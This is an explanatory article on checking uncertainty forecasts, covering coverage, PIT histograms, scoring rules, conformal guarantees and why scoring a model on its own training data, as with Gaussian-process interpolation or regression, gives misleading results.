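# Evaluating uncertainty forecasts on reused data, and how sample splitting and cross-fitting help

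## What is an uncertainty forecast, and how is it checked?

An uncertainty forecast, or probabilistic forecast, gives a probability to every value an unknown quantity might take. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature and wind speed, central banks for inflation, and engineers for the output of simulations that take too long to run at every setting. With a single-value prediction, such as 20 °C, evaluators can check only how far it was from the outcome. A probabilistic forecast also implies how often errors of each size will occur. A single outcome can almost never refute that, so evaluators have to compare many forecasts, as a group, with what happened.

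Analysts often make this comparison on observations already used to fit the model, choose its settings or correct its probabilities. The result can look much better than it would on new cases, and occasionally much worse. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces the usual remedy, splitting the data, to a 1931 study by Larson, who observed that people mostly apply a regression equation to cases that were not used to derive it.

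### Intervals and coverage

The forecast takes the form of a predictive distribution. For each input x it consists of a cumulative distribution function F(z | x), the probability that the outcome y at that input is no larger than z. The input might be a place and a date, or the dimensions of a part in a simulation. An interval for any level follows from F. The central interval at level 1 − α leaves out a probability of α/2 at each end:

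C(x) = [F⁻¹(α/2 | x), F⁻¹(1 − α/2 | x)]

At the 90% level, α is 0.1, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is m ± 1.645s.

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. With N test cases (xⱼ, yⱼ), and with 1{·} equal to 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise,

coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ 1{yⱼ ∈ C(xⱼ)}

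The evaluator compares this share with the stated level. In a plot from the conference slides *Design-marginal calibration of gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion, 2026), 90% prediction intervals for a function of one variable contain the true curve at only about 73% of inputs, so the intervals are too narrow.

### The PIT value and its histogram

Coverage tests one level at a time, and forecasts that pass at 90% may fail at 50%. The probability integral transform (PIT) value covers every level at once. It is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the value that occurred:

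uⱼ = F(yⱼ | xⱼ)

In words, it is the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome landed. If the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and the thermometer shows 22, the PIT value is 0.84. When outcomes really do come from the forecast distributions, and those are continuous, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the probability that F(Y) ≤ u equals the probability that Y ≤ F⁻¹(u), which is u. (For distributions with jumps, evaluators break the ties at random.)

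An outcome lies inside the central interval when its PIT value lies between α/2 and 1 − α/2. A histogram of PIT values therefore also shows coverage, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007). With 20 bins, the coverage of the 90% interval is the area of the central 18 bins, and the coverage of the 50% interval is the area of the central 10.

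The shape of the histogram indicates the kind of error. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) illustrates this with outcomes that follow a standard normal distribution. If the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, too many outcomes land in its tails. PIT values then pile up near 0 and 1, the histogram is U-shaped, and the 90% interval of ±0.82 contains about 59% of outcomes. If the forecast's standard deviation is 2, outcomes cluster near its middle, the histogram has a hump around one half, and the 90% interval of ±3.29 contains 99.9% of outcomes. Biased forecasts produce a sloped histogram. When they are too low, outcomes land at high percentiles and the bins rise to the right.

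A U shape is good evidence that forecasts are too narrow, but forecasts of the right width can also produce one. This happens when half of them are too high and half are too low, because each bias raises one end of the U.

The KS distance (for Kolmogorov–Smirnov) condenses the histogram into one number, the largest gap between the empirical distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution:

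KS = max over u of | (1/N) Σⱼ 1{uⱼ ≤ u} − u |

A KS distance near zero means that the PIT values are close to uniform. The distance does not show the direction of the error. In the example above, with many test cases, it is about 0.16 for both the narrow and the wide forecast. The coverage of a central interval can miss its stated level by at most twice the KS distance, because coverage is the difference between two values of the cumulative PIT distribution. At the 90% level, the narrow forecast's coverage falls short by 31 percentage points, close to the limit of 32.

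### Calibrated and useless

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and an evaluator can measure it without seeing any outcomes, for instance by averaging the widths of the prediction intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

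An example by Pion and Vazquez shows how little calibration can guarantee by itself. The unknown function is constant, f(x) = c, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The forecast at x is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As x goes from 0 to 1, this mean runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, although the function never moves. At x = 0.975 the forecast is centred 1.96 too high, and at x = 0.025 it is centred 1.96 too low. Yet the PIT value at x is

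F(c | x) = Φ(c − c − Φ⁻¹(x)) = 1 − x

which is exactly uniform when x is. The errors at one end of the range offset those at the other, and on average over the design measure (the probability distribution from which the inputs come, written μ) the calibration is perfect.

A normal distribution centred on c at every input, with standard deviation 0.1, is a far better forecast but does worse on this check. The true value is always at its median, so every PIT value is 0.5 and the KS distance is 0.5, compared with zero for the forecast whose mean ranges over the whole real line. The larger distance correctly reflects that a standard deviation of 0.1 is too wide for a forecast whose centre is always right, but PIT values are a poor basis for choosing between these two forecasts.

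### Proper scoring rules

Evaluators who want calibration and sharpness in one figure use a scoring rule, a penalty S(F, y) for issuing the distribution F when y occurs. The rule is proper if, for every pair of distributions P and Q, outcomes drawn from Q satisfy

E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)]

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q then has no reason to report anything else. The idea began with the meteorologist Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

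The two most common rules for real-valued outcomes are the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With p the density of F,

log score = −log p(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Lower is better in both. Older work may use the opposite sign. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, for example, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards, so higher is better.

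For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the log score for an outcome y is ½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²). The first term grows with the width of the forecast, and the second grows with the square of the miss, measured in standard deviations. A miss of ten standard deviations adds 50, so one overconfident forecast can dominate an average. The CRPS penalizes large misses less heavily, growing roughly in proportion to their size. It has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value.

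Both rules sort out the constant function. The wandering forecast has an average log score of 1.42 and an average CRPS of 0.56. The narrow forecast centred on c scores −1.38 and 0.02. (Log scores can be negative because a density can exceed 1.)

Gneiting and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with four forecasters. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a state s from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean s and variance 1. The ideal forecaster issued that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored s and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster issued an equal mixture of the ideal distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, issued the ideal distribution with one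 of three flaws each time. It was shifted up by a half, shifted down by a half, or had its variance raised to 1.69. All four forecasters produced essentially flat PIT histograms.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
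| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The forecasters have similar coverage, but the widths and both scores rank them in the same order. This agreement is partly luck, because a proper score guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Gaussian-process interpolation

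The running example in what follows is a method that produces a full predictive distribution from a handful of exact observations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Engineers use it to stand in for a slow simulation f. They run the simulation at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, collect the outputs in a vector y, and condition the process on them. If the process has mean zero beforehand, the forecast at a new input x is normal, with mean and variance

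m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the values at inputs x and x′. K is the matrix of covariances among the observed inputs, and k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each observed input.

For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length scale, and the only data come from a single run at x₁. At x₁, the forecast's mean is f(x₁) and its standard deviation is zero. At a distance ℓ from x₁, the mean is 0.61 f(x₁) and the standard deviation is 0.80. The standard deviation approaches 1 far from x₁.

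The length scale is a hyperparameter, a setting that shapes how the model is fitted. Doubling it, with no new run, cuts the standard deviation at that same input from 0.80 to 0.47. The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so once the hyperparameters are fixed, the width of the forecast depends on where the engineer ran the simulation, not on what it returned. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, warn that the variance can then be a poor guide to the real error. A length scale that is too long makes the forecasts overconfident, and one that is too short makes them underconfident.

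Analysts choose the hyperparameters from the data, usually by maximum likelihood or cross-validation. *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation* (Petit, Bect and colleagues, 2021) compares selection criteria, several of which are built from the log score and the CRPS. An engineer can thus use the same score on the same runs to choose a model and later to evaluate it.

### What each step takes from the data

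Building and checking a forecast involves up to four steps, and each uses the observations differently. Fitting uses them to determine the forecasts directly. In Gaussian-process interpolation, for example, the observed outputs are part of the formula for the mean. Tuning compares candidate hyperparameters by their results on some set of observations and keeps the best. It may set only a single number, such as a length scale, but every later forecast depends on that number.

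Recalibration adjusts the probabilities of an already fitted model. Wessel and Allen's *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) describes a version in which the analyst collects PIT values, estimates the function T(u) that gives the share of them at or below u, and replaces F with T(F). For the narrow normal forecast described earlier, about 21% of PIT values lie below 0.05, so the corrected forecast assigns about 21% probability to the region that used to get 5%. The PIT values may come from the training data or, more commonly, from a separate calibration set.

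Test data should be used only to compute the final results. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the usual division, in which training data are used to fit the models, validation data to choose among them, and test data to measure the performance of the final model. Recalibration is part of training, so it should not use the test data. If an analyst looks at the test score and then changes the model, the test set has become development data, even if it is still called a test set.

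When there are too few observations to set some aside for testing, analysts use cross-validation. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into K parts, often five or ten, fit the model on all parts but one, and forecast the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, so every observation has a forecast from a model fitted without it. In leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation, K equals the number of observations, so each observation is forecast from all the others. Pion describes the resulting forecasts as pseudo-test distributions, which substitute for the test set the engineer lacks. Analysts use them both to choose hyperparameters and to judge how well the chosen model will do.

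How much can coverage, PIT values and scores differ from their values on new inputs when we compute them on data also used to fit, tune or recalibrate the forecasts? What do independent test data, a single sample split and a rotated split each measure, and what are the drawbacks of each?

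## Which kind of calibration should the check measure?

Coverage is an average, and forecasts that reach 90% under one average can miss it under another. Before choosing test data, an evaluator has to decide what to hold fixed and what to let vary. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) lists three things that can be held fixed: the training data, the input of the new case and its outcome. Holding each one fixed or letting it vary gives eight notions of validity. Fixing the outcome matters mainly in classification, where an evaluator may want to report a spam filter's error rate on genuine email separately. For real-valued forecasts, the choices about the training data and the input matter most.

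### The targets and their formulas

Let D be the data set behind the forecasts and C_D(x) the resulting interval at input x. If the inputs of future cases come from the design measure μ, the coverage of these particular forecasts is

c(D) = P(Y ∈ C_D(X) | D), with X ~ μ

Post-data calibration at level 1 − α means that c(D) = 1 − α for the data set actually observed. It is also design-marginal, because the new input X varies according to μ. When the outcome is a deterministic function of the input, as with a simulation f, nothing else varies, and the formula becomes

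c(D) = μ({x : f(x) ∈ C_D(x)})

Coverage is then the share of the input space, weighted by μ, where the interval contains the truth.

Training-averaged calibration requires only that E[c(D)] = 1 − α, where the expectation runs over all the data sets that might have been observed. Calibration at a single input is about

c(D, x) = P(Y ∈ C_D(x) | D, X = x)

and c(D) is the average of this quantity over μ.

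| Target | Fixed | Averaged over | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-data, design-marginal | Data set | Inputs, outcomes | c(D) = 1 − α |
| Training-averaged, design-marginal | Nothing | Data sets, inputs, outcomes | E[c(D)] = 1 − α |
| Single input, post-data | Data set, input | Outcomes | c(D, x) = 1 − α |
| Single input, training-averaged | Input | Data sets, outcomes | E[c(D, x)] = 1 − α |

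The same variants of calibration apply to PIT values. For a simulation, post-data and design-marginal calibration of the whole distribution means that μ({x : F_D(f(x) | x) ≤ u}) = u for every u between 0 and 1, where F_D is the forecast built from D. Training-averaged calibration requires only that the expected value of the left-hand side equal u for every such u.

### Why a deterministic function needs an average over inputs

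A deterministic simulation always returns the same output for the same input. Once the data set is fixed, the interval at x either contains f(x) or does not, so c(D, x) is 1 or 0 and cannot be 90%. Frequencies between 0 and 1 are possible only when the input varies.

Pion and Vazquez also argue that, away from the observed inputs, no single value of f(x) can contradict a Gaussian forecast outright, because the forecast gives positive density to every real number. An engineer who sees a miss of ten standard deviations will rightly distrust the model, but that is a judgement of plausibility, and there is no frequency at x to compare with the stated 90%. Coverage over μ is a frequency, so the engineer can estimate it by running the simulation at fresh inputs and may find that it differs from the stated 90%.

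The probability that the Gaussian-process model gives at each input is an average over functions. If f were drawn from the process, with the right kernel, 90% of the functions compatible with the data would pass through the 90% interval at x. But the engineer has only one function, and its standardized errors (f(x) − m(x))/s(x), collected across inputs, need not follow a standard normal distribution. Pion and Vazquez find that they generally depart from it substantially, especially in the tails.

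### The verdict depends on the design measure

Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the true curve at every input from 0 to 0.9 and miss it everywhere from 0.9 to 1. If future inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, coverage is exactly 90%. If high inputs are more common, with density 2x, coverage is 0.9², or 81%. If low inputs are more common, with density 2(1 − x), coverage is 99%. The forecasts and the true curve are the same in all three cases, but the forecasts are calibrated in the first, overconfident in the second and underconfident in the third.

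The wandering forecast of a constant function, whose PIT value at x is 1 − x, is just as fragile. If inputs come only from the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, every PIT value lies below 0.5 and the KS distance jumps from 0 to 0.5. (The coverage of the 90% interval is still 90%, so an evaluator who looked only at that level would notice nothing.)

For a deterministic function, no set of intervals can have 90% coverage under every input distribution. Coverage is 100% under a distribution concentrated on inputs where the intervals contain the true value, and 0% under one concentrated on the other inputs. When outcomes are random, calibration at every input is possible in principle, and it would carry over to any input distribution. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, notes that calibration on average over one input distribution does not imply calibration at every input.

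The check should measure calibration on the cases where people will use the forecasts, which may be distributed differently from the training data. For instance, an engineer searching for the best design will consult the model mostly near promising inputs, where coverage may be poor even if it is good over the whole range.

Coverage can drop sharply when a model is applied to a new population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. On test data from the original source, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, and four models met the target. On a cohort from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, coverage ranged from 21% to 25%. The same measurements can mean different things in different hospitals, so a change of μ alone may not explain the whole drop.

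### An average over training sets can hide every failure

Suppose an engineer was equally likely to get either of two training sets. The model's 90% intervals cover 80% of new cases if it is trained on the first set and 100% if it is trained on the second. Training-averaged coverage is (80% + 100%)/2 = 90%, which matches the stated level, yet neither fitted model is calibrated. With the first training set, the intervals miss 20% of new cases, twice the 10% that the forecasts imply.

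Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the extreme case, in which 90% of training sets lead to 100% coverage and the other 10% lead to none, so the average is still 90%. If every possible training set yields 90% coverage, the average must also be 90%.

The conformal prediction literature calls coverage averaged over data sets "marginal" and coverage for one data set "training-conditional". Pion and Vazquez use "design-marginal" in two senses. They describe their own target as both post-data and design-marginal, which is consistent because the data set stays fixed while the input varies. In their discussion, however, they write that conformal methods guarantee "design-marginal rather than training-conditional coverage", where the term refers to a guarantee that also averages over training sets. It is clearer to reserve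 "design-marginal" for the average over inputs and to call the average over data sets "training-averaged".

### What split conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction methods use a model's errors on known cases to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. In the simplest form, split conformal prediction, the distribution of coverage across data sets is known exactly.

An analyst fits a model m to one part of the data, then computes a score, such as the absolute error |y − m(x)|, for each of n other cases, called the calibration points. The analyst takes the k-th smallest score, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and gives every new case the interval m(x) ± q.

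The new case and the calibration points are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If they are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is at most q with probability k/(n + 1). With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, k is 91 and the probability is 91/101, or 0.901. This holds for any model, but a poor one will have wide intervals.

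The probability of 0.901 averages over calibration sets as well as new cases. Once the analyst has a particular calibration set, q is a fixed number, and the coverage of the intervals is G(q), where G is the distribution function of the scores. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, applying G to the calibration scores yields 100 independent uniform numbers. G(q) is the 91st smallest of them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use this argument to show that

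c(D) ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

which here is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 45% of calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%, and about one in 18 to coverage below 85%. The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

| Calibration points | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Beta(28, 3) | 0.903 | 0.052 | 15% |
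| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.900 | 0.009 | Under 0.001% |

In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) also warn, using the case with 30 points, that each deployment gets one draw from this distribution and the usual guarantee controls only the distribution's mean.

An analyst who wants more assurance can use a higher threshold. With 100 calibration points, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st reduces the chance of coverage below 90% from 45% to about 6%. The intervals become wider, and their average coverage is 94%. Vovk gives a simpler but cruder rule, which raises the stated level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to keep the chance that coverage falls short of the target below δ. For a 90% target and δ = 0.1, this rule needs more than 115 calibration points, because with fewer the raised level exceeds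 100%.

The coverage an evaluator measures varies even more, because the test set is finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives from the beta law that measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution across repetitions of the whole exercise. With 100 calibration points, using a test set of 100 points raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to about 0.042.

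Other conformal methods have no such law. Full conformal prediction sets no data aside and refits the model for every candidate value of the new outcome. Its training-averaged guarantee is as good as split conformal prediction's. But for continuous inputs, Bian and Barber construct a regression algorithm that gives full conformal prediction almost no coverage on close to 10% of training sets when the target is 90% and the sample is large. Their algorithm is contrived, and ordinary ones may behave well, but the result rules out a post-data guarantee that holds for every algorithm.

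### Can forecasts be calibrated at every input?

A patient may care little about average coverage over all patients. Vovk describes a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure. The natural remedy would be intervals that reach 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data.

When inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee this, even on average over training sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by comparing two distributions. For any input x and any value y, the second distribution is the same as the first, except that with a tiny probability ε a case has exactly the input x and the outcome y. Other cases never land exactly at x, so under the second distribution the outcome there is always y, and the interval at x must contain y for at least 90% of training sets. But if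 ε is much smaller than 1/n, a training set of n cases will almost never include one of the added cases, so the interval must also contain y about 90% of the time under the first distribution. Because this holds for every y, the interval has infinite length with a probability of at least 90%.

Calibrating within groups is a workable compromise. The analyst divides the inputs into bins in advance and computes a separate conformal threshold for each, which guarantees the target coverage within every bin, on average over data sets. However, each threshold is computed from fewer points. For a 90% target, a bin with fewer than nine calibration points gets an infinite interval.

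Another option is to group cases by the forecast they received. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, arrange several such notions in order of strength. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires for every y that

P(Y > y | F) = 1 − F(y)

Auto-calibration means that among all cases that receive the same forecast F, the outcomes follow F. Threshold calibration is weaker because it conditions only on F(y), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y. For example, of the days with a 30% forecast chance of more than 10 mm of rain, 30% should have more than 10 mm. Requiring uniform PIT values is weaker still, at least for smooth forecasts. The wandering forecast passes the PIT check but fails auto-calibration, because whenever its mean is c + 1.96, the outcome is still c. Allen and colleagues argue that conditioning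 on the forecast instead of the input avoids the impossibility result, and they build conformal methods with guarantees of this kind. These methods issue a band of distributions that contains a calibrated one, so the guarantee is useful only if the band is thin.

### One fitted model or a procedure for many

Someone who will rely on one fitted model needs post-data calibration, over a design measure that matches the intended use, because data sets that were never observed won't affect their decisions. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes the conformal average as running over a "hypothetical ensemble of calibration sets", and with few data the actual set can be far from typical.

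If thousands of laboratories will each fit the same software to their own data, its designer has good reason to ask about training-averaged coverage, which is the expected share of all their intervals that will contain the truth. The designer should also examine how much coverage varies between laboratories, since a laboratory with 80% coverage is not helped by another having 100%. The choice of measure also affects how to evaluate it, because, as Vovk notes, cross-validation estimates the training-averaged error rate decently but the post-data rate poorly.

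Statisticians have also defined calibration for a whole procedure that infers unknown parameters. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, consider procedures that take an initial belief π about a parameter θ, together with data y, and return a new distribution. For a single parameter, let Q_y be the distribution function that comes out. The procedure is strongly calibrated if

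θ ~ π and y ~ P_θ imply Q_y(θ) ~ uniform(0, 1)

where P_θ is the model that generates the data. This is a PIT check with the true parameter in the role of the outcome, and it averages over parameters and data sets together. To test it, an analyst simulates many parameters from π, generates a data set from each, runs the procedure and checks whether the resulting values are uniform.

Bayesian inference passes if its prior and model are the ones that generated the parameters and data. A procedure that ignores the data and returns π unchanged also passes, so a procedure can have this kind of calibration, too, without learning anything from the data.

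Weak calibration requires only that the output distributions, averaged over simulated data sets, reproduce π. It is easier to test because the analyst needs only samples from the output, but plainly wrong procedures can satisfy it. In an example by Cockayne and colleagues, θ is standard normal and y is θ plus standard normal noise. Bayesian inference returns a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. "Mirror Bayes" flips the sign of the data, which changes the mean to −y/2 and leaves the variance the same. Both outputs average to a standard normal, so both procedures are weakly calibrated, but the 90% intervals of mirror Bayes contain θ only about 54% of the time.

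Frequentist coverage is a stricter standard, in which θ stays fixed and only the data vary. Cockayne and colleagues note that, in general, no procedure can be expected to achieve it exactly. Neither standard conditions on the analyst's actual data set.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the simulation test to that data set. The usual test, simulation-based calibration checking (SBC), draws parameters from the prior, so most of the data sets it simulates may be unlike the real one. Posterior SBC instead draws parameters from their distribution given the observed data. It then simulates new data from each draw and repeats the inference on the observed and simulated data together (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). If the computation is sound, the drawn parameters should have uniform PIT values under the updated distributions. The test can expose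 faulty inference for the data set at hand, but it cannot show how often the model's intervals will contain real outcomes, because the model itself generates the new data.

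## What goes wrong when a forecast is scored on its own training points?

The easiest way to check a fitted model is to compare its forecasts with the outcomes used to fit it. But if an engineer fits a Gaussian process to the outputs of 30 simulation runs and builds 90% intervals from it, all 30 outputs will fall inside their intervals, however bad the model is.

### Interpolation passes every time

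At an observed input xᵢ, the covariance vector k(xᵢ) is the i-th column of K. Multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the formulas for the mean and variance reduce to

m(xᵢ) = yᵢ

s²(xᵢ) = k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − k(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 0

At each training input, the forecast puts all its probability on the value the engineer observed, yᵢ, so its 50% and 90% intervals are both that single point. Pion and Vazquez point out that coverage on the training inputs is therefore 100% at every level and carries no information about coverage over the design measure. This is true for any kernel. For example, doubling the length scale narrows the forecasts at new inputs but leaves coverage on the training inputs at 100%.

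The scoring rules also fail, because they give the forecast the best possible score at every training point. The CRPS is zero, and the log score is minus infinity because the density is infinite.

PIT values at training points depend on implementation details, because the forecast distribution jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the outcome. Without tie-breaking, every PIT value is 1 and the KS distance is 1, the worst possible. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, each PIT value is a random number between 0 and 1, and the histogram looks perfectly calibrated. Software often adds a tiny constant λ to the diagonal of K to keep the matrix inversion stable. For small λ, the error at a training point is roughly proportional to λ and the standard deviation to √λ, so the error is small relative to the standard deviation. Every PIT value is then close to 0.5, and so is the KS distance. The forecasts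 at new inputs are practically the same in all three cases.

### Linear regression passes too easily

Fitting moves most models' predictions partway towards the training outcomes. In linear regression, the leverage hᵢ measures how far the fitted value at point i moves when the outcome yᵢ moves by one unit. A leverage of 1 means the fitted value moves by the full unit, as in interpolation. With smaller leverages, the same failure is partial, and a short calculation gives its size.

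Suppose there are 50 points and 20 coefficients. The outcomes are y = Xβ + ε, where the noise terms are independent and normal with a known variance σ². Least squares gives the fitted values

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

and hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of H. The leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, so here they average 20/50 = 0.4. For simplicity, let every leverage equal 0.4.

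The error in the fitted value is (Hε)ᵢ. Because H is symmetric and H² = H, this error has variance σ²hᵢ, and its covariance with the noise term εᵢ is also σ²hᵢ. The residual at a training point is εᵢ − (Hε)ᵢ, so

training variance = σ²(1 − 2hᵢ + hᵢ) = σ²(1 − hᵢ) = 0.6σ²

Now take a fresh outcome at the same input, with new noise εᵢ*. The fit has not seen this noise, so the covariance is zero and

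fresh variance = σ²(1 + hᵢ) = 1.4σ²

A simple "plug-in" forecast is normal with mean ŷᵢ and standard deviation σ, as if the coefficients were known exactly. Its 90% interval is ŷᵢ ± 1.645σ. On average over the noise, its coverage is

training points: 2Φ(1.645/√0.6) − 1 = 96.6%

fresh outcomes: 2Φ(1.645/√1.4) − 1 = 83.6%

The forecast intervals are too narrow, since 16.4% of fresh outcomes fall outside them, compared with the 10% that the forecasts imply. But only 3.4% of training outcomes fall outside, so an analyst who checks the intervals on the training data concludes that they are too wide. The PIT histogram has a U shape on fresh outcomes and a hump on the training data.

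An analyst who acts on the training check will make the forecasts worse. Narrowing the intervals until they cover 90% of the training points cuts their coverage of new outcomes to 72%. The correct intervals, which allow for error in the coefficients, look too wide on the training data by an even larger margin than the plug-in intervals do.

| Half-width of the interval | Coverage of training points | Coverage of fresh outcomes |
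|---|---|---|
| 1.27σ (narrowed to fit the training data) | 90.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.64σ (plug-in) | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| 1.95σ (correct) | 98.8% | 90.0% |

When σ is unknown, maximum likelihood narrows the forecast in this way automatically, because it estimates σ² by the mean squared residual, which is 0.6σ² on average. Statisticians usually divide the sum of squared residuals by 30 (the number of points minus the number of coefficients) instead of 50. This removes the bias in the variance estimate but not the error from treating the estimated coefficients as known.

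The log score is misleading as well. For the plug-in forecast, its expected value is ½ log(2πσ²) plus half the error variance divided by σ². That second term is 0.3 on the training points and 0.7 on fresh outcomes, so the training score is too good by

0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 = 20/50 per point

or 20 in total, one for each coefficient. With σ = 1, the average score is 1.22 on the training points and 1.62 on fresh outcomes. A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would score 1.42, the best possible average on fresh outcomes. (The CRPS shows the same pattern, with 0.45 on training points, 0.67 on fresh outcomes and 0.56 for the true distribution.)

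The average gap is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, even when the leverages are unequal. Adding a useless predictor to this regression therefore improves the expected training score by 0.01 per point and worsens the expected score on fresh outcomes by the same amount.

All of this assumes that the fresh outcomes are observed at the training inputs. At new inputs, the fit is usually less certain. If the predictors are normally distributed, the counterpart of leverage at a new input averages 20/29, or about 0.69, so the plug-in intervals cover less than 83.6% of outcomes.

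### Logistic regression cannot fail two standard checks

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient survives, logistic regression gives each case i a probability

pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−ηᵢ)), with ηᵢ = a + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₖxᵢₖ

where ηᵢ is the log-odds. Clinical researchers often summarize the calibration of such a model in two numbers. One is the mean error, the difference between the observed event rate and the average forecast probability. The other is the calibration slope. As *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines it, the evaluator fits a second logistic regression to the outcomes, with the model's log-odds η̂ as its only predictor:

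log-odds of the event = α + β η̂ᵢ

The slope β should be 1. If it is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, which is the usual sign of overfitting. For example, with α = 0 and a slope of 0.8, the event occurs in about 91% of cases with a 95% forecast and about 9% of cases with a 5% forecast.

On the training data, maximum likelihood fixes both numbers in advance. At the maximum, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each coefficient is zero. These conditions, called the score equations, are

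Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 for each predictor j

The first equation makes the mean error exactly zero. Multiplying the first equation by â and the others by their coefficients b̂ⱼ, then adding them all up, gives

Σᵢ η̂ᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

This equation and the first one are the score equations of the evaluator's second regression at α = 0 and β = 1. Unless all the forecasts are equal, that regression has only one solution, so the slope on the training data is 1 and the intercept is 0. This holds whenever the maximum exists, even if the predictors are pure noise.

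Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, define a hierarchy of calibration levels. The lowest, mean calibration, requires the average forecast to match the event rate. The next, weak calibration, requires a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration intercept of 0. Every maximum-likelihood logistic regression with an intercept reaches both levels on its own training data.

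In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated logistic regressions with ten predictors and calculated the calibration slope on 50,000 new cases, using the true log-odds instead of random outcomes. In one setting, 20% of patients had the event, and the predictors could rank a patient with the event above one without it 90% of the time. A widely used formula gave a recommended sample size of 255 patients for this setting. Models trained on 255 patients had a slope of 1 on their training data but averaged about 0.80 on new cases. Raising that average to 0.90 took 482 patients, and the training slope was still 1.

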